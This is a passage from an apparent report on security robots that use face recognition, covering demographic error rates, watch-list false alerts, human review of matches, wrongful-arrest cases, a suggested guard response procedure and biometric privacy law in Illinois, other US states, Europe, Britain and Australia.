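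False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. NIST traces the differences to similarity scores that are higher for some groups than for others. Suppose two different white men typically score 0.3 against each other and two different Black women 0.4. If the threshold for a match is 0.6, more pairs of Black women will reach it by chance. NPL found more false positives but fewer misses for Black women than for Black men, as would happen if all the women's scores were higher.

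A single threshold produces unequal error rates because scores differ between demographic groups. NIST attributes these differences to training data that lacks diversity and to developers who don't train their software to equalise false positives. Anatomical similarity also contributes to false matches, most obviously between twins.

### Ratios and absolute rates

The Federation illustrates the two ways of comparing groups with software that errs on 2% of men and 4% of women. If a new version halves both rates, the absolute difference falls from two percentage points to one, but the error rate for women is still twice the rate for men.

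Companies that sell the technology prefer absolute rates. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms had an FMR above 1% for any group in NIST's test on American mugshots. It also cited one algorithm with an FMR of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. NIST replies that a search repeats the comparison for every face in the gallery. At those rates, in a search against 400 faces from their own group, a Black man unknown to the system would have a 9.5% chance of a false match and a Black woman a 33% chance.

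For somebody unlocking a phone, the absolute error rate matters more than the ratio between groups, because twice a negligible risk is still negligible. A site manager also needs absolute numbers to know how many alerts the guards must handle. The ratio matters to people who pass watch-list cameras across a city, because it determines who gets stopped when the software is wrong. Even if a city's cameras produce only ten false alerts a year, people have good reason to object if eight fall on one group.

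The stadium example shows the combined effect of the ratio and the watch list. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 visitors belong to a minority, and the watch list holds 500 people. The false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 100,000 within the minority, 1 in a million within the majority, and zero between members of different groups.

| | Minority is 20% of the list | Minority is 50% of the list |
|---|---|---|
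| False alerts about the minority | 10 | 25 |
| False alerts about the majority | 16 | 10 |
| Minority's share of false alerts | 38% | 71% |
| Minority visitor's risk, compared with a majority visitor's | 2.5 times | 10 times |

Both columns use the same software, so a supplier can truthfully report one differential while two customers experience very different ones. NPL similarly said that in searches of the police database, the mix of people police search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does.

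With a staff gallery, misses matter more to the people scanned than false matches do. If a robot had the Cognitec software's miss rates at a threshold of 0.90 and met each employee ten times a night, each night guards would needlessly challenge a typical Black employee 1.3 times, a white employee 0.9 times and an Asian employee 0.2 times. A Black employee might reasonably conclude that the guards were picking on them.

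Few offices would need such a strict threshold. At 0.70, the software missed no more than 0.3% of white, Asian or Black people. It also falsely matched 72% of Black women, but it compared each of them with 180,000 pictures, about 30,000 of which showed Black women. If all the false matches came from those 30,000, the FMR was about 1 in 24,000. At that rate, a Black woman who broke into an office with 400 Black women on its staff would have a 1.7% chance of passing as one of them. A site with a small gallery can therefore choose a threshold that keeps misses rare for all three groups, at least with pictures as good as NPL's.

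### What a buyer can do about it

Choosing a better algorithm is the least expensive remedy and may be the most effective. As early as 2019, NIST found that the algorithms with the smallest demographic differences in one-to-many searches were also among the most accurate (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*), so a buyer doesn't have to give up accuracy to get fairness.

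The Federation followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their product to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and ROC reduced their ratios for region, sex and age. SenseTime's ratios rose, and the other four companies had mixed results. A newer version may not have a smaller differential, so a buyer needs results for the exact version on the robot.

NIST recommends setting the threshold so that the FPIR is acceptable for the group with the highest rate. In the stadium where half of the listed people are from the minority, this means setting the threshold for minority visitors, which gives majority visitors even fewer false alerts. It also causes more misses, possibly spread unevenly, as in NPL's results at 0.90. Users may resist the change. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police forces successfully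 lobbied to keep using a biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

Giving each group its own threshold would in theory avoid this trade-off, but the software would first have to guess each passer-by's race and sex. Those guesses would add errors and give people another reason to object. NIST notes that systems usually have no way to adjust to the person in the picture.

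A quality filter, which rejects poor pictures before the search, can prevent some errors, but it can also be unfair to dark-skinned employees. If the camera underexposes dark skin, the filter will reject more of their pictures, and a robot that treats anyone whose picture is rejected as a stranger will send guards after them more often. The robot should instead take another picture in better light or ask for a badge. The filter also can't prevent false matches in good pictures.

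On-site tests are better at measuring a group's miss rate than its false match rate. Suppose that 40 of an office's 400 employees are Black and agree to have their results counted separately. If the robot encounters each of them ten times, the test produces 400 results. But the same people tend to be missed repeatedly, so a measured miss rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A test of this size can reveal a serious problem but not a small one.

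Five patrol pictures of each of the 40 people give only 7,800 comparisons within the group for measuring false matches. That is enough to detect a false match rate of 1 in 200, which would produce about 39 false matches, but too few to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000. To measure differences between groups at that level, the buyer needs independent tests with thousands of people in each group.

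## Acting on an alert

A wrong match harms nobody until someone acts on it. For example, a robot in a shopping-centre car park might match a woman with an entry on its watch list and send the new picture and the stored one to a guard's phone or a control-room operator. The operator compares the two, then dismisses the alert, keeps watching, speaks to her through the robot's loudspeaker or sends a guard.

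Meanwhile she keeps walking at 1.4 m/s and covers 420 m in the five minutes a guard might need to arrive, so an operator who wants to stop her has to decide within seconds. London's police have less of this problem because they stand near their cameras. The law firm CMS's case summary, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, describes an "engagement officer" who assesses whether each match is viable.

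A "no match" alert from a staff gallery gives the operator less information than a match does, because it comes with one picture and no name. The operator has nothing to compare the picture with and can only ask the person for a badge.

### What the robot does by itself

eWeek reports that the RT-G, the spherical Chinese police robot, is advertised as able to respond to disturbances autonomously or summon officers. It reportedly rolls at up to 35 km/h and carries nets, tear gas, grenades and sound-wave devices. Footage shows it chasing suspects and knocking them down. The article doesn't say whether a face match started any of these chases or whether an officer was steering.

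No robot is known to have physically stopped someone because of a face match. The better-documented robots leave that to people. SMP's S5.2 turns its zoom camera to follow a person and sends the guards a photograph, and Knightscope offered Huntington Park's police alerts.

If a robot fired a net at every match, nobody could catch a mistake before it acted. At the looser threshold in the stadium example, it would net 25 innocent visitors along with four listed people. Speaking is safer, but the harm depends on what the robot says. "Please show your badge" does little harm to an employee the software failed to recognise, but announcing over a loudspeaker that someone is banned accuses them in front of everybody nearby.

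### How well people compare faces

Most people easily recognise friends and relatives but are generally poor at matching unfamiliar faces, according to *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They do even worse with faces from racial groups they have had less contact with. A guard may therefore be least reliable with some of the people the software most often confuses.

Knowing the machine's answer also affects how people judge faces. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed volunteers pairs of faces already labelled on screen as the same person, different people or unresolved. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that the labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the rest. In all three experiments, people did worse on wrongly labelled pairs, and they followed the labels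 even when told to ignore them. The second paper found that time pressure increases reliance on automation, which is a problem for an operator with a few seconds to decide.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* summarises five experiments in which Carragher and Hancock gave people a simulated face matching aid that was right more than 90.5% of the time. People did better with the aid than they had done alone, but never as well as the aid alone, because they overruled some of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones. The researchers had added errors that the real software behind the simulation did not make. These may have been easier to spot than real errors, which tend to involve faces that look alike.

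*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) came closer to working conditions by using a real system's answers and a set of faces as ethnically mixed as London. Only 10% of the pairs showed two different people. No participant matched the system's perfect score. People were equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or only the system's yes or no, but with only a yes or no they leaned towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Because the system made no mistakes, the experiment can't show how often people would have caught one.

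Mistakes are much rarer on the street than in these experiments. Based on the London figures, an officer who approved every alert without checking it would be right 99.5% of the time, so even a careful officer gets little practice at spotting a false one.

### Why look-alikes get past the guard

Multiplying the software's error rate by the guard's is valid only if the guard is no more likely to err on faces the software has matched than on other pairs of strangers. At the stadium's looser threshold, the software wrongly matches one unlisted visitor in 2,000. If a guard mistakes one pair of strangers in 20 for the same person, multiplying the rates suggests that both checks would wrongly match only one visitor in 40,000, reducing false alerts from 25 per event to about one.

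A guard checking an alert sees only pairs of faces that the software has already picked out as similar, which are harder to tell apart than random pairs of strangers, most of whom look nothing alike. If blur misled the software, it also hides the differences from the guard. The Federation of American Scientists cites studies in which people missed many of the errors that automatic systems made, and others in which adding a weaker human judgement made the combined result worse.

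Figures from London give a rough idea of how much the check achieves. The Metropolitan Police say that officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025. Officers may have noticed the difference or may not have reached them, so the check prevented at most four of the ten stops. If the stadium's guards also rejected 40% of false alerts, 15 false ones would remain. If they also wrongly dismissed one in ten correct alerts, 19% of the remaining alerts would be correct, only slightly better than the 14% before the check.

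A guard can judge an alert much better by using information that face matching ignores, such as height, build, tattoos and where the person was yesterday. A robot's wide camera often has the whole body in view, so the robot could send a full-length picture with the close-up of the face. The watch-list entry could include the listed person's height.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

In 2024 police in central London stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, after live facial recognition mistook him for his brother, who was on the watch list. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that officers held Thompson for 30 minutes, although he showed them several identity documents, and demanded his fingerprints. When he declined, they threatened to arrest him, as CMS also reports. He later challenged the force's policy in the High Court and lost.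 A later section covers the judgment.

Brothers can look alike to people as well as to software, so comparing the two pictures more carefully might not have helped. The details on his documents did not match the entry on the list, and that should have settled the matter in a minute or two. The officers continued to hold him even though they had this second proof of identity.

The force reports much milder treatment the following year. Officers spoke to the other six of the ten falsely flagged people for less than five minutes each and arrested none of them. These are the police's own figures, but they suggest that a wrong alert needn't delay an innocent person for half an hour.

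### Wrongful arrests in the United States

American police have made far more damaging mistakes, mostly by searching databases for a face from a recording rather than by watching passers-by. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine wrongful arrests by March 2026, but Yu and Wessler name 14 people in *more than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) puts the total at 15 by June.

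Kentucky police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. His case appears to be a sixteenth, because Kentucky isn't among the states that the ACLU lists. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing.

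Sixteen is small compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police made with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it. But sixteen is a minimum, because some police don't tell the court how they found a suspect, and the person arrested may never find out.

That nearly happened to Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonating account holders withdrew thousands of dollars from banks in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator emailed a security camera picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name and photograph.

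The bank's investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the woman as a suspect in the first county's case, so a software suggestion from a search by an unknown person looked like an identification backed by another police force.

The detectives compared the pictures themselves and thought the two women looked alike. They didn't check whether Williams had ever been to Maryland. She hadn't, and her location-tagged social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma. One of the frauds involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected with the accounts, and nobody followed that up either.

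In June 2021 Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base. A routine identity check at the gate turned up the Maryland warrants, and guards detained her. She spent six months in jail and lost her job. When prosecutors dropped the last charges in mid-December, the jail released her halfway across the country from home, without a phone or money. Yu and Wessler work for the ACLU, which represents Williams, so this is her side's account.

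In at least seven of the known cases, police used a line-up to confirm the software's suggestion. If one person was chosen for resembling the culprit and the others resemble the culprit less, a witness will naturally pick the look-alike. The line-up then repeats the software's mistake but looks like independent evidence. Under New York's rules, a match was already only a lead, but police there still arrested Trevis Williams after such a line-up. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described.

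Detroit police can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. This stricter rule came from the settlement of a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in 2020. Indiana has a similar protection in law. Unlike the instruction to "treat it as a lead", these rules specify what evidence an officer still needs.

### A casino in Reno

The case closest to a security robot's work began with a private company's camera at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada. When Jason Killinger, a lorry driver, walked in on 17 September 2023, the casino's software reported a 99.9% match with a man the casino had banned, according to CDLLife's *Trucker wrongly detained through casino's AI identification software now suing officer*. The two men differed considerably in height and weight.

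A Reno police officer arrested Killinger. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes the body camera recording, in which the officer says, "Could legitimately be you have a doppelgänger running around", but adds that the two men look strikingly similar. Killinger, in handcuffs, insists that he is not the banned man. The officer ignores him and cites the software's 100% match. The officer had thought of the right explanation but gave more weight to the percentage, which was only a similarity score and would also be high for a doppelgänger.

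The banned man's offence had been sleeping on the premises. Even if the match had been right, handcuffs would have been a severe response.

Killinger settled with the casino and then sued the officer. In August 2026 he asked for the names of 168 other people allegedly identified through the casino's software, to find out whether there was a pattern of wrongful arrests (Conneller, 2026, *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others Flagged*). Many of those matches may have been right. By September the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, were supporting his case (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*).

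### Arrests of wanted people

Police justify acting quickly on alerts by pointing to the arrests that result. The Metropolitan Police credit live facial recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, or about 96 for each false alert. More than a quarter of the arrests concerned violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. In total, the force has made over 1,400 arrests using the technology, and more than 1,000 of those people have been charged or cautioned.

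Alerts can lead officers to people they would be unlikely to recognise themselves, because a typical watch list holds thousands of faces. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, cameras picked out a man the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. His was one of 61 arrests there in two days. In Lewisham that July, an alert led officers to a registered sex offender who was breaking a court order by hiding his internet history. He went to prison for 20 months.

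The figures don't show how many of the 962 the police would have found anyway, or what the same officers would have achieved without cameras. Nearly all the alerts were right, but only 46% led to arrests. An alert without an arrest isn't necessarily a failure, because some listed people are only under court conditions that officers want to check. At the carnival, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had breached their conditions.

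A private robot would probably bring smaller benefits. London's results depend on officers beside the camera and a list of people whom the police have grounds to arrest or check. A shopping centre's list mostly contains people it wants to keep out. Its guards would have to call the police about anyone more dangerous, and a fast alert is less useful if they are ten minutes away.

### A response procedure

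None of the robot makers' material described here includes a procedure for guards. The procedure below is based on the cases and experiments above, and a site would have to adapt it to local law.

1. Treat the match as a lead. The alert should read "possible match" and show both face pictures, a full-length view, the score beside the threshold, and the reason for the listing. Mueller and colleagues' results are an argument against showing only a yes or no, and the Reno arrest is an argument against showing a bare percentage. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU told CBS News that the technology "does not and cannot produce matches", only possible leads.
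2. If two people are available, have each compare the pictures before hearing the other's opinion. Pairs can do better than individuals, but people also copy a partner's wrong answer. The site can occasionally slip in a pair of look-alikes whose identities it knows, to see whether the guards are still looking properly.
3. Ask for a second proof of identity, and accept it. A staff badge or driving licence provides evidence that doesn't depend on the face. The guard should check the name and date of birth against the entry, where it has them. Many watch-list entries have no name, and then the guard can compare height, build and tattoos, but should let the person go if doubt remains.
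4. Set a time limit, such as five minutes. Without one, an innocent person has to stay until they have convinced the guard, which Thompson couldn't do in half an hour with several documents.
5. Never detain anyone on a match alone. That includes blocking the door or holding on to someone's bag. If the guard has just seen a theft, the theft is a separate reason to act. A guard who calls the police should tell them that software suggested the name and whether anyone has confirmed it, so that the suggestion doesn't harden into an identification as it did in Maryland.
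6. Record the outcome of every alert, including "person left" and "could not tell". Gaps in such records helped Rite Aid's bad entries go unnoticed. The record should also include how long the guard kept the person waiting.
7. Offer a way to complain. The guard should hand over a card with the time, the place, and the contact details of someone who can correct the list and wasn't involved in the stop. The site should suspend an entry that has produced a confirmed false match until someone has checked its picture, or the same visitor may face the same questions next week.

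Some entries call for a faster response, such as one for a man who has threatened to kill an employee. The guards can warn the employee, lock an inner door and call the police while the robot keeps him in view. They can do all of this without touching him, and if he turns out to be someone else, the site has inconvenienced a few people for ten minutes.

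## The law on private sites and in workplaces

A robot has to compute a template of a person's face before it can check whether they work at the site. Employees can sign a consent form before the robot starts work, but a visiting lorry driver who has never heard of the robot will have her face processed before anyone can ask her permission. A private operator's legal position depends largely on whether this brief search, which finds no match, needs permission, and the answer varies from place to place.

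### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) applies to private companies that collect fingerprints, voiceprints, or scans of the eye, hand or face. Before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, a company must tell that person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be signed electronically.

The company must publish a policy for destroying the data once they have served their original purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from them. It may share them only with consent or in a few other cases, such as under a warrant.

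BIPA lets an employer make the release a condition of employment. A warehouse can therefore refuse to employ someone who won't join its staff gallery, unless a union agreement or another employment law prevents it.

Watch lists are much harder to run lawfully. BIPA has no general exception for security or crime prevention, so a shop would need a signed release from the shoplifter it wants to keep out. A company that charged other businesses to use its templates might also break the ban on profiting from them, which applies even with the person's consent.

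BIPA doesn't cover state and local government agencies, contractors while they are working for those agencies, or financial institutions subject to the main federal law on financial privacy.

Perkins Coie's *BIPA's Government Contractor Exemption* describes how an Illinois appeals court interpreted that last exemption in April 2026. Cornerstone Services, which supports disabled people, got 60% to 73% of its revenue from a state department. A former employee sued over its fingerprint time clock, and Cornerstone argued that its government work exempted it. The court ruled that a contractor with private clients can still use the exemption, but only for work within the scope of the government contract. A security company whose robot patrols both a city bus depot and a private car park could therefore claim the exemption only for the depot.

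### Does a stranger's template count?

The closest thing to an answer comes from a case about Facebook. Clayton Zellmer had never used the site, but friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software turned his face into a string of numbers called a "face signature". The software compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition, then deleted it whether or not it matched. A robot that compares faces with a staff gallery and deletes the data of anyone who isn't in it does almost the same thing.

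The first judge in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* thought it unreasonable to make Facebook get consent from "every stranger whose face happened to be caught on camera". In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, disagreed, because BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data and so covers people who have no relationship with the company. Facebook's owner, Meta, still won, because the court decided that the face signature couldn't identify Zellmer and so wasn't a biometric identifier.

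A robot operator could make the same argument, but relying on it would be risky. The court accepted a Meta manager's evidence that the signature was an abstract list of numbers that didn't correspond to features such as the eyes or nose. The templates that face recognition software uses to identify people correctly are also like this. Zellmer stayed anonymous because Facebook had no named template to compare with his signature and deleted the signature immediately. If a robot keeps a stranger's template to recognise them on its next round, the operator's argument is much weaker.

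The ruling was also limited to the evidence in that case, which Zellmer had failed to rebut. The judges left open whether creating a face signature and deleting it almost immediately would count as collecting it. Williams, a lawyer, points out in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Could Lower BIPA Risk but Threat Remains* that the decision doesn't bind Illinois courts, but thinks it may help companies whose access control systems discard scans that don't match.

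Federal judges in Illinois have ruled both for and against companies in BIPA cases. According to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*, one judge dismissed a case about X's processing of photographs because the plaintiff hadn't alleged that the resulting codes could identify anyone. Troutman Pepper Locke describe a 2023 case about cameras in lorries, in which another judge held that a plaintiff doesn't have to allege that the company used the data to identify them. The two rulings are consistent if BIPA covers data that could identify a person, whether or not the company uses the data that way. Grande's *Trucking Co. Can't Ditch Ill. Suit Over Workers' Face Scans* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a third judge let drivers sue HMD Trucking over face scans from cameras in its lorries.

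Switching off a robot's face matching may not protect its operator from a lawsuit, because even a camera that only detects people can lead to one. Biometric Update's *Scope and contours of BIPA biometric identifiers and information* describes a claim about Arlo home security cameras, which filmed people making deliveries. The product didn't include full facial recognition, but it could tell humans from animals and let owners search for videos with people in them. The court allowed the claim to proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that the software mapped faces from infrared and visible light. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't show that the cameras did this.

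### What a violation costs

Anyone can sue a company that violates their rights under BIPA. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual loss if that is higher. If the person wins, the company may also have to pay their legal fees. People have five years to sue. Ferrero (2025), in *Clarifying Biometric Privacy Rights*, counts several thousand BIPA lawsuits since 2018.

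In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided that a new claim arises each time a company scans the same person in violation of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The court invited the legislature to look at the problem, and in August 2024 the legislature amended the act so that a person can recover damages only once if a company repeatedly collects the same data from them by the same method.

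DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that on 1 April 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois applied the limit on damages to cases already under way. The judges also noted that damages under the act are discretionary.

Whether BIPA damages are counted per scan or per worker matters a great deal for patrol robots, because they scan the same people repeatedly. If a robot scans 60 night workers ten times a night for 250 nights, and none of them has signed a release, it makes 150,000 unauthorized scans. Damages would be $150 million at $1,000 per scan, but $60,000 if each worker can recover only once. An operator that also shares the data with someone else can face a second claim from each worker, because BIPA treats disclosure separately.

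The amendment gives much less protection to the operator of a robot in a shopping centre, where most of the faces belong to different people. If 10,000 visitors could each claim $1,000, the claims would total $10 million even if the robot had scanned each visitor only once.

Settlements usually come to less than $1,000 per person. Privacy World's *2025 Year in Review Biometric Privacy Litigation* (2025) lists a settlement that gives between 65,000 and 125,000 people a share, worth about $51.75 million in total, in a facial recognition company, or between $414 and $796 each before any legal fees. Another company agreed to pay $47.5 million to at least 150,000 people, or at most $317 each, and a third agreed to pay $8.75 million over face or voice models of about 660,000 students, or about $13 each.

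### The maker, the site and the guard company

BIPA doesn't necessarily make every company that handles a robot's face data liable. In a case about face templates on Samsung phones, the same federal appeals court decided that a company violates these parts of the act only if it controls the data. The court reasoned that supplying a tool that can capture biometric data isn't the same as controlling the data (Mayer Brown, 2026). The plaintiffs had argued that users couldn't disable the face feature and that Samsung decided how their phones stored the data, but the court found that this wasn't enough to show control (opinion on FindLaw).

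Gold (2025), in *Does a Security Company Have the Right to Collect Biometric Identifiers?*, describes a similar result in California, where delivery drivers sued a maker of home security cameras under BIPA. The court dismissed the claim because the drivers hadn't alleged that the maker itself obtained or possessed their data, but it let them amend the claim.

A robot maker that sells a machine and leaves the gallery on the customer's own server could use the same defence. A maker that rents out the robot and does the matching on its own computers would find that defence harder to use. SMP Robotics' 2019 models, for example, recognised faces through a cloud service, and whoever ran that service and decided what to keep might well have had control of the data.

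Guard companies have a separate defence. Ogletree Deakins reports that in January 2026 an Illinois appeals court ruled for staffing agencies that had enrolled workers in another company's biometric time clock. The court found that the agencies had helped the other company collect data but had not collected it themselves. A guard company that only photographs new employees for its client's robot may be in the same position, but it probably isn't if it keeps the gallery itself.

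A supplier's advertising can also lead to a lawsuit against a site. Two baseball fans sued the Chicago Cubs and two security companies in September 2025, relying heavily on an article on one security company's website. The article mentioned the Cubs' stadium and the company's use of facial recognition, but didn't explicitly connect the two. The Cubs denied using the technology, and the fans dropped the case in October but kept the right to refile it, according to Front Office Sports' *Facial Recognition Tech Suit Against Cubs Dismissed* (2025). Robot makers' brochures often advertise more face matching than anyone has shown to be in use, so a site that leaves the feature off should check that its supplier doesn't suggest the site uses it.

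### The Chicago delivery robots

On 9 October 2026, customers filed two lawsuits in Chicago that could affect almost any robot with a camera. The defendants, Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, run small robots that deliver food along the city's pavements. Oberoi's Chicago Sun-Times article, *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers' hands and face*, describes the complaints.

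Mitchell Breidinger received an order from a Coco robot in September 2025, and Barry Schain received three from Serve robots. Both say nobody told them the robots were collecting biometric data. Neither had asked for robot delivery, according to TechRadar's *Chicago lawsuits claim delivery robots collected personal information without authorization*, which cites the Associated Press.

The plaintiffs allege that when customers unlock the lid to get their food, the robots' cameras and laser distance sensors (lidar) capture the three-dimensional shape of their faces and hands. They also allege that the robots scan the faces, hands and bodies of people they pass on the pavement. The plaintiffs say that Coco shares data with OpenAI for training AI, and that Serve licenses video and lidar data to other companies to train their models. They want to represent other customers too, and seek the usual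 $1,000 or $5,000 for each violation.

Both companies deny the claims. Coco's head of government relations, Carl Hansen, called the lawsuit "frivolous" and said the company had not collected biometric data in Chicago, so it could not have shared any. Serve said its robots use cameras and sensors to navigate safely. It said it does not use the data to identify people and does not design its systems to do so.

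The court will first have to consider whether a sensor that measures a face to avoid a collision makes a "scan of face geometry". Lidar measures the shape of everything around the robot, including faces. A coarse set of distance measurements may be enough to steer around a pedestrian but far too little to recognise one. If the court follows the reasoning in the Facebook case, the plaintiffs will need to show that the data could identify someone. The Arlo ruling suggests that they may at least get past the first stage.

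If the plaintiffs win on that point, patrol robots that don't match faces will be at risk in Illinois too, because they also navigate with cameras and laser sensors. If the companies win because their robots can't identify anybody, that defence won't help an operator whose robot recognises staff.

The allegations about training data are also relevant to robots, because a robot's maker may want to use patrol video to improve its software. If the data include face templates, BIPA requires consent before the site passes them on and prohibits anyone who holds them from profiting from them. A site should settle in its contract whether the maker may use the recordings at all.

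### Elsewhere in the United States

Texas also requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing their face geometry for a commercial purpose, though the consent doesn't have to be written. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion to settle a case about face recognition in photographs. When an employer collects the data for security, the law presumes that this purpose ends when the employee leaves, and the employer then has up to a year to destroy the data. An amendment that took effect in January 2026 clarifies that a photograph of someone online doesn't count as consent unless that person made it public.

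Washington state is more lenient towards security robots. Its 2017 biometric law covers commercial purposes but excludes security purposes, including preventing shoplifting. A later law on health data also covers biometric data and lets consumers sue, but it doesn't protect people acting as employees. It also has an exception for preventing crime, though the company has to show that the exception applies.

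Portland, Oregon, has banned private companies from using face recognition in places open to the public since January 2021. A robot in a shopping centre there may not match faces against a watch list, but the ban doesn't generally cover a warehouse that is closed to the public. Since July 2021, New York City has required shops, restaurants and entertainment venues that collect customers' biometric data to put up a sign at every customer entrance, and has barred them from selling the data. They don't need customers' consent, and the rule doesn't cover employees.

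The Federal Trade Commission can act anywhere in the country against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. The commission used this power against Rite Aid over its badly run watch list. It can therefore act against a shop for using a system it never tested, even in a state with no biometric law. A shop that promises not to use face recognition and then uses it could also be acting deceptively.

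### Europe and the United Kingdom

European data protection law covers facial recognition on any private site, and there is no separate statute for faces. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using anyone's personal data. It also treats biometric data used to identify someone as a "special category", like health records, and forbids their use unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

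Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but it works badly for a robot that roams a building. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, describes a very similar case in its 2020 guidelines on video cameras. A hotel uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have consented, but the system has to scan all the other guests to find them. The board considers this unlawful unless the other guests have consented too.

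In its example of building access, however, a company may use face recognition for people who have given explicit consent, if each person starts the scan, for instance by pressing a button, and anyone can use a badge or key instead. A patrol robot that scans whoever comes into view doesn't meet the condition that each person start the scan.

Consent is also weak evidence of what employees want, because somebody who depends on their employer for a wage may not feel able to refuse. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so regulators generally accept it from employees only if they have a real alternative and suffer no disadvantage for choosing it. In Illinois, by contrast, an employer can make signed consent a condition of the job.

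British companies that scan faces to find criminals without consent usually rely on an exception for preventing or detecting unlawful acts. They must show that the processing is necessary and serves a substantial public interest. Page, who teaches law at the University of Birmingham, points out in *Two Cameras, Two Rules* that "unlawful" includes civil wrongs as well as crimes, and that some shops have admitted to processing data about "troublemakers". Page wants private users to follow the same limits as the police. The rules the government began consulting on in December 2025 would cover only law enforcement, so a private robot would stay under general data protection law.

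A company that claims facial recognition is "necessary" can't ignore a less intrusive method that would do the job reasonably well, though it doesn't have to show that nothing else could possibly work. Badges, radio tags and person detection are often good enough, which makes a robot that recognises staff harder to justify. A company that wants to match faces needs to explain why these methods aren't enough, preferably with records of stolen badges or break-ins.

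### Two decisions by European regulators

Britain's regulator, the ICO, applied this test to fixed devices in February 2024. Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, and associated organisations had used face recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. The ICO found that they had failed to show why this was necessary when ID cards or fobs could do the same job. They hadn't actively offered employees an alternative, and employees had little power to refuse. The ICO ordered them to stop, and to destroy within three months any biometric data they weren't legally obliged to keep. Serco said it would comply.

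A robot operator could fairly argue that guarding a warehouse is more important than recording working hours, particularly if someone could reach dangerous chemicals with a borrowed badge. But the employer still has to make that argument for the specific site, and employees still need a realistic way to object.

In 2021, Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €3.15 million for using facial recognition to enforce a watch list. The company had installed cameras in dozens of shops to find people whom courts had banned from them, a narrower list than most shops keep. Mercadona said the system checked and deleted each visitor's data within 0.3 seconds, but the regulator objected that the company was processing the faces of every customer, including children, and of its own staff, to find a few people. The fine fell to €2.52 million because Mercadona paid promptly. The company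 had already abandoned the system.

British shops that use Facewatch do much the same, but with a list that involves no court. The ICO closed its investigation of Facewatch without a penalty. The GDPR requires a judgement about what is necessary, and two regulators applying similar rules can judge differently. The EU's AI Act adds duties for some biometric systems. This report discusses the Act's effect on police and public crowds later.

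### Australia and China

Between 2018 and 2021, the Australian hardware chain Bunnings used face recognition in more than 60 shops to find people it associated with theft or violence. The system deleted a non-matching customer's data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds. In 2024, Australia's privacy commissioner decided that Bunnings had still collected sensitive information and had broken the law by doing so without consent.

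In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned part of that decision. It agreed that even such a brief collection counts, but found that Bunnings didn't need consent because it could reasonably believe the system was necessary to deal with serious retail crime and protect people from violence. The tribunal upheld the findings that the company had not told customers enough and lacked proper privacy practices. An Australian shop with a documented problem of violence can therefore argue for a watch list, but it must tell customers about it and have its privacy procedures ready before using it.

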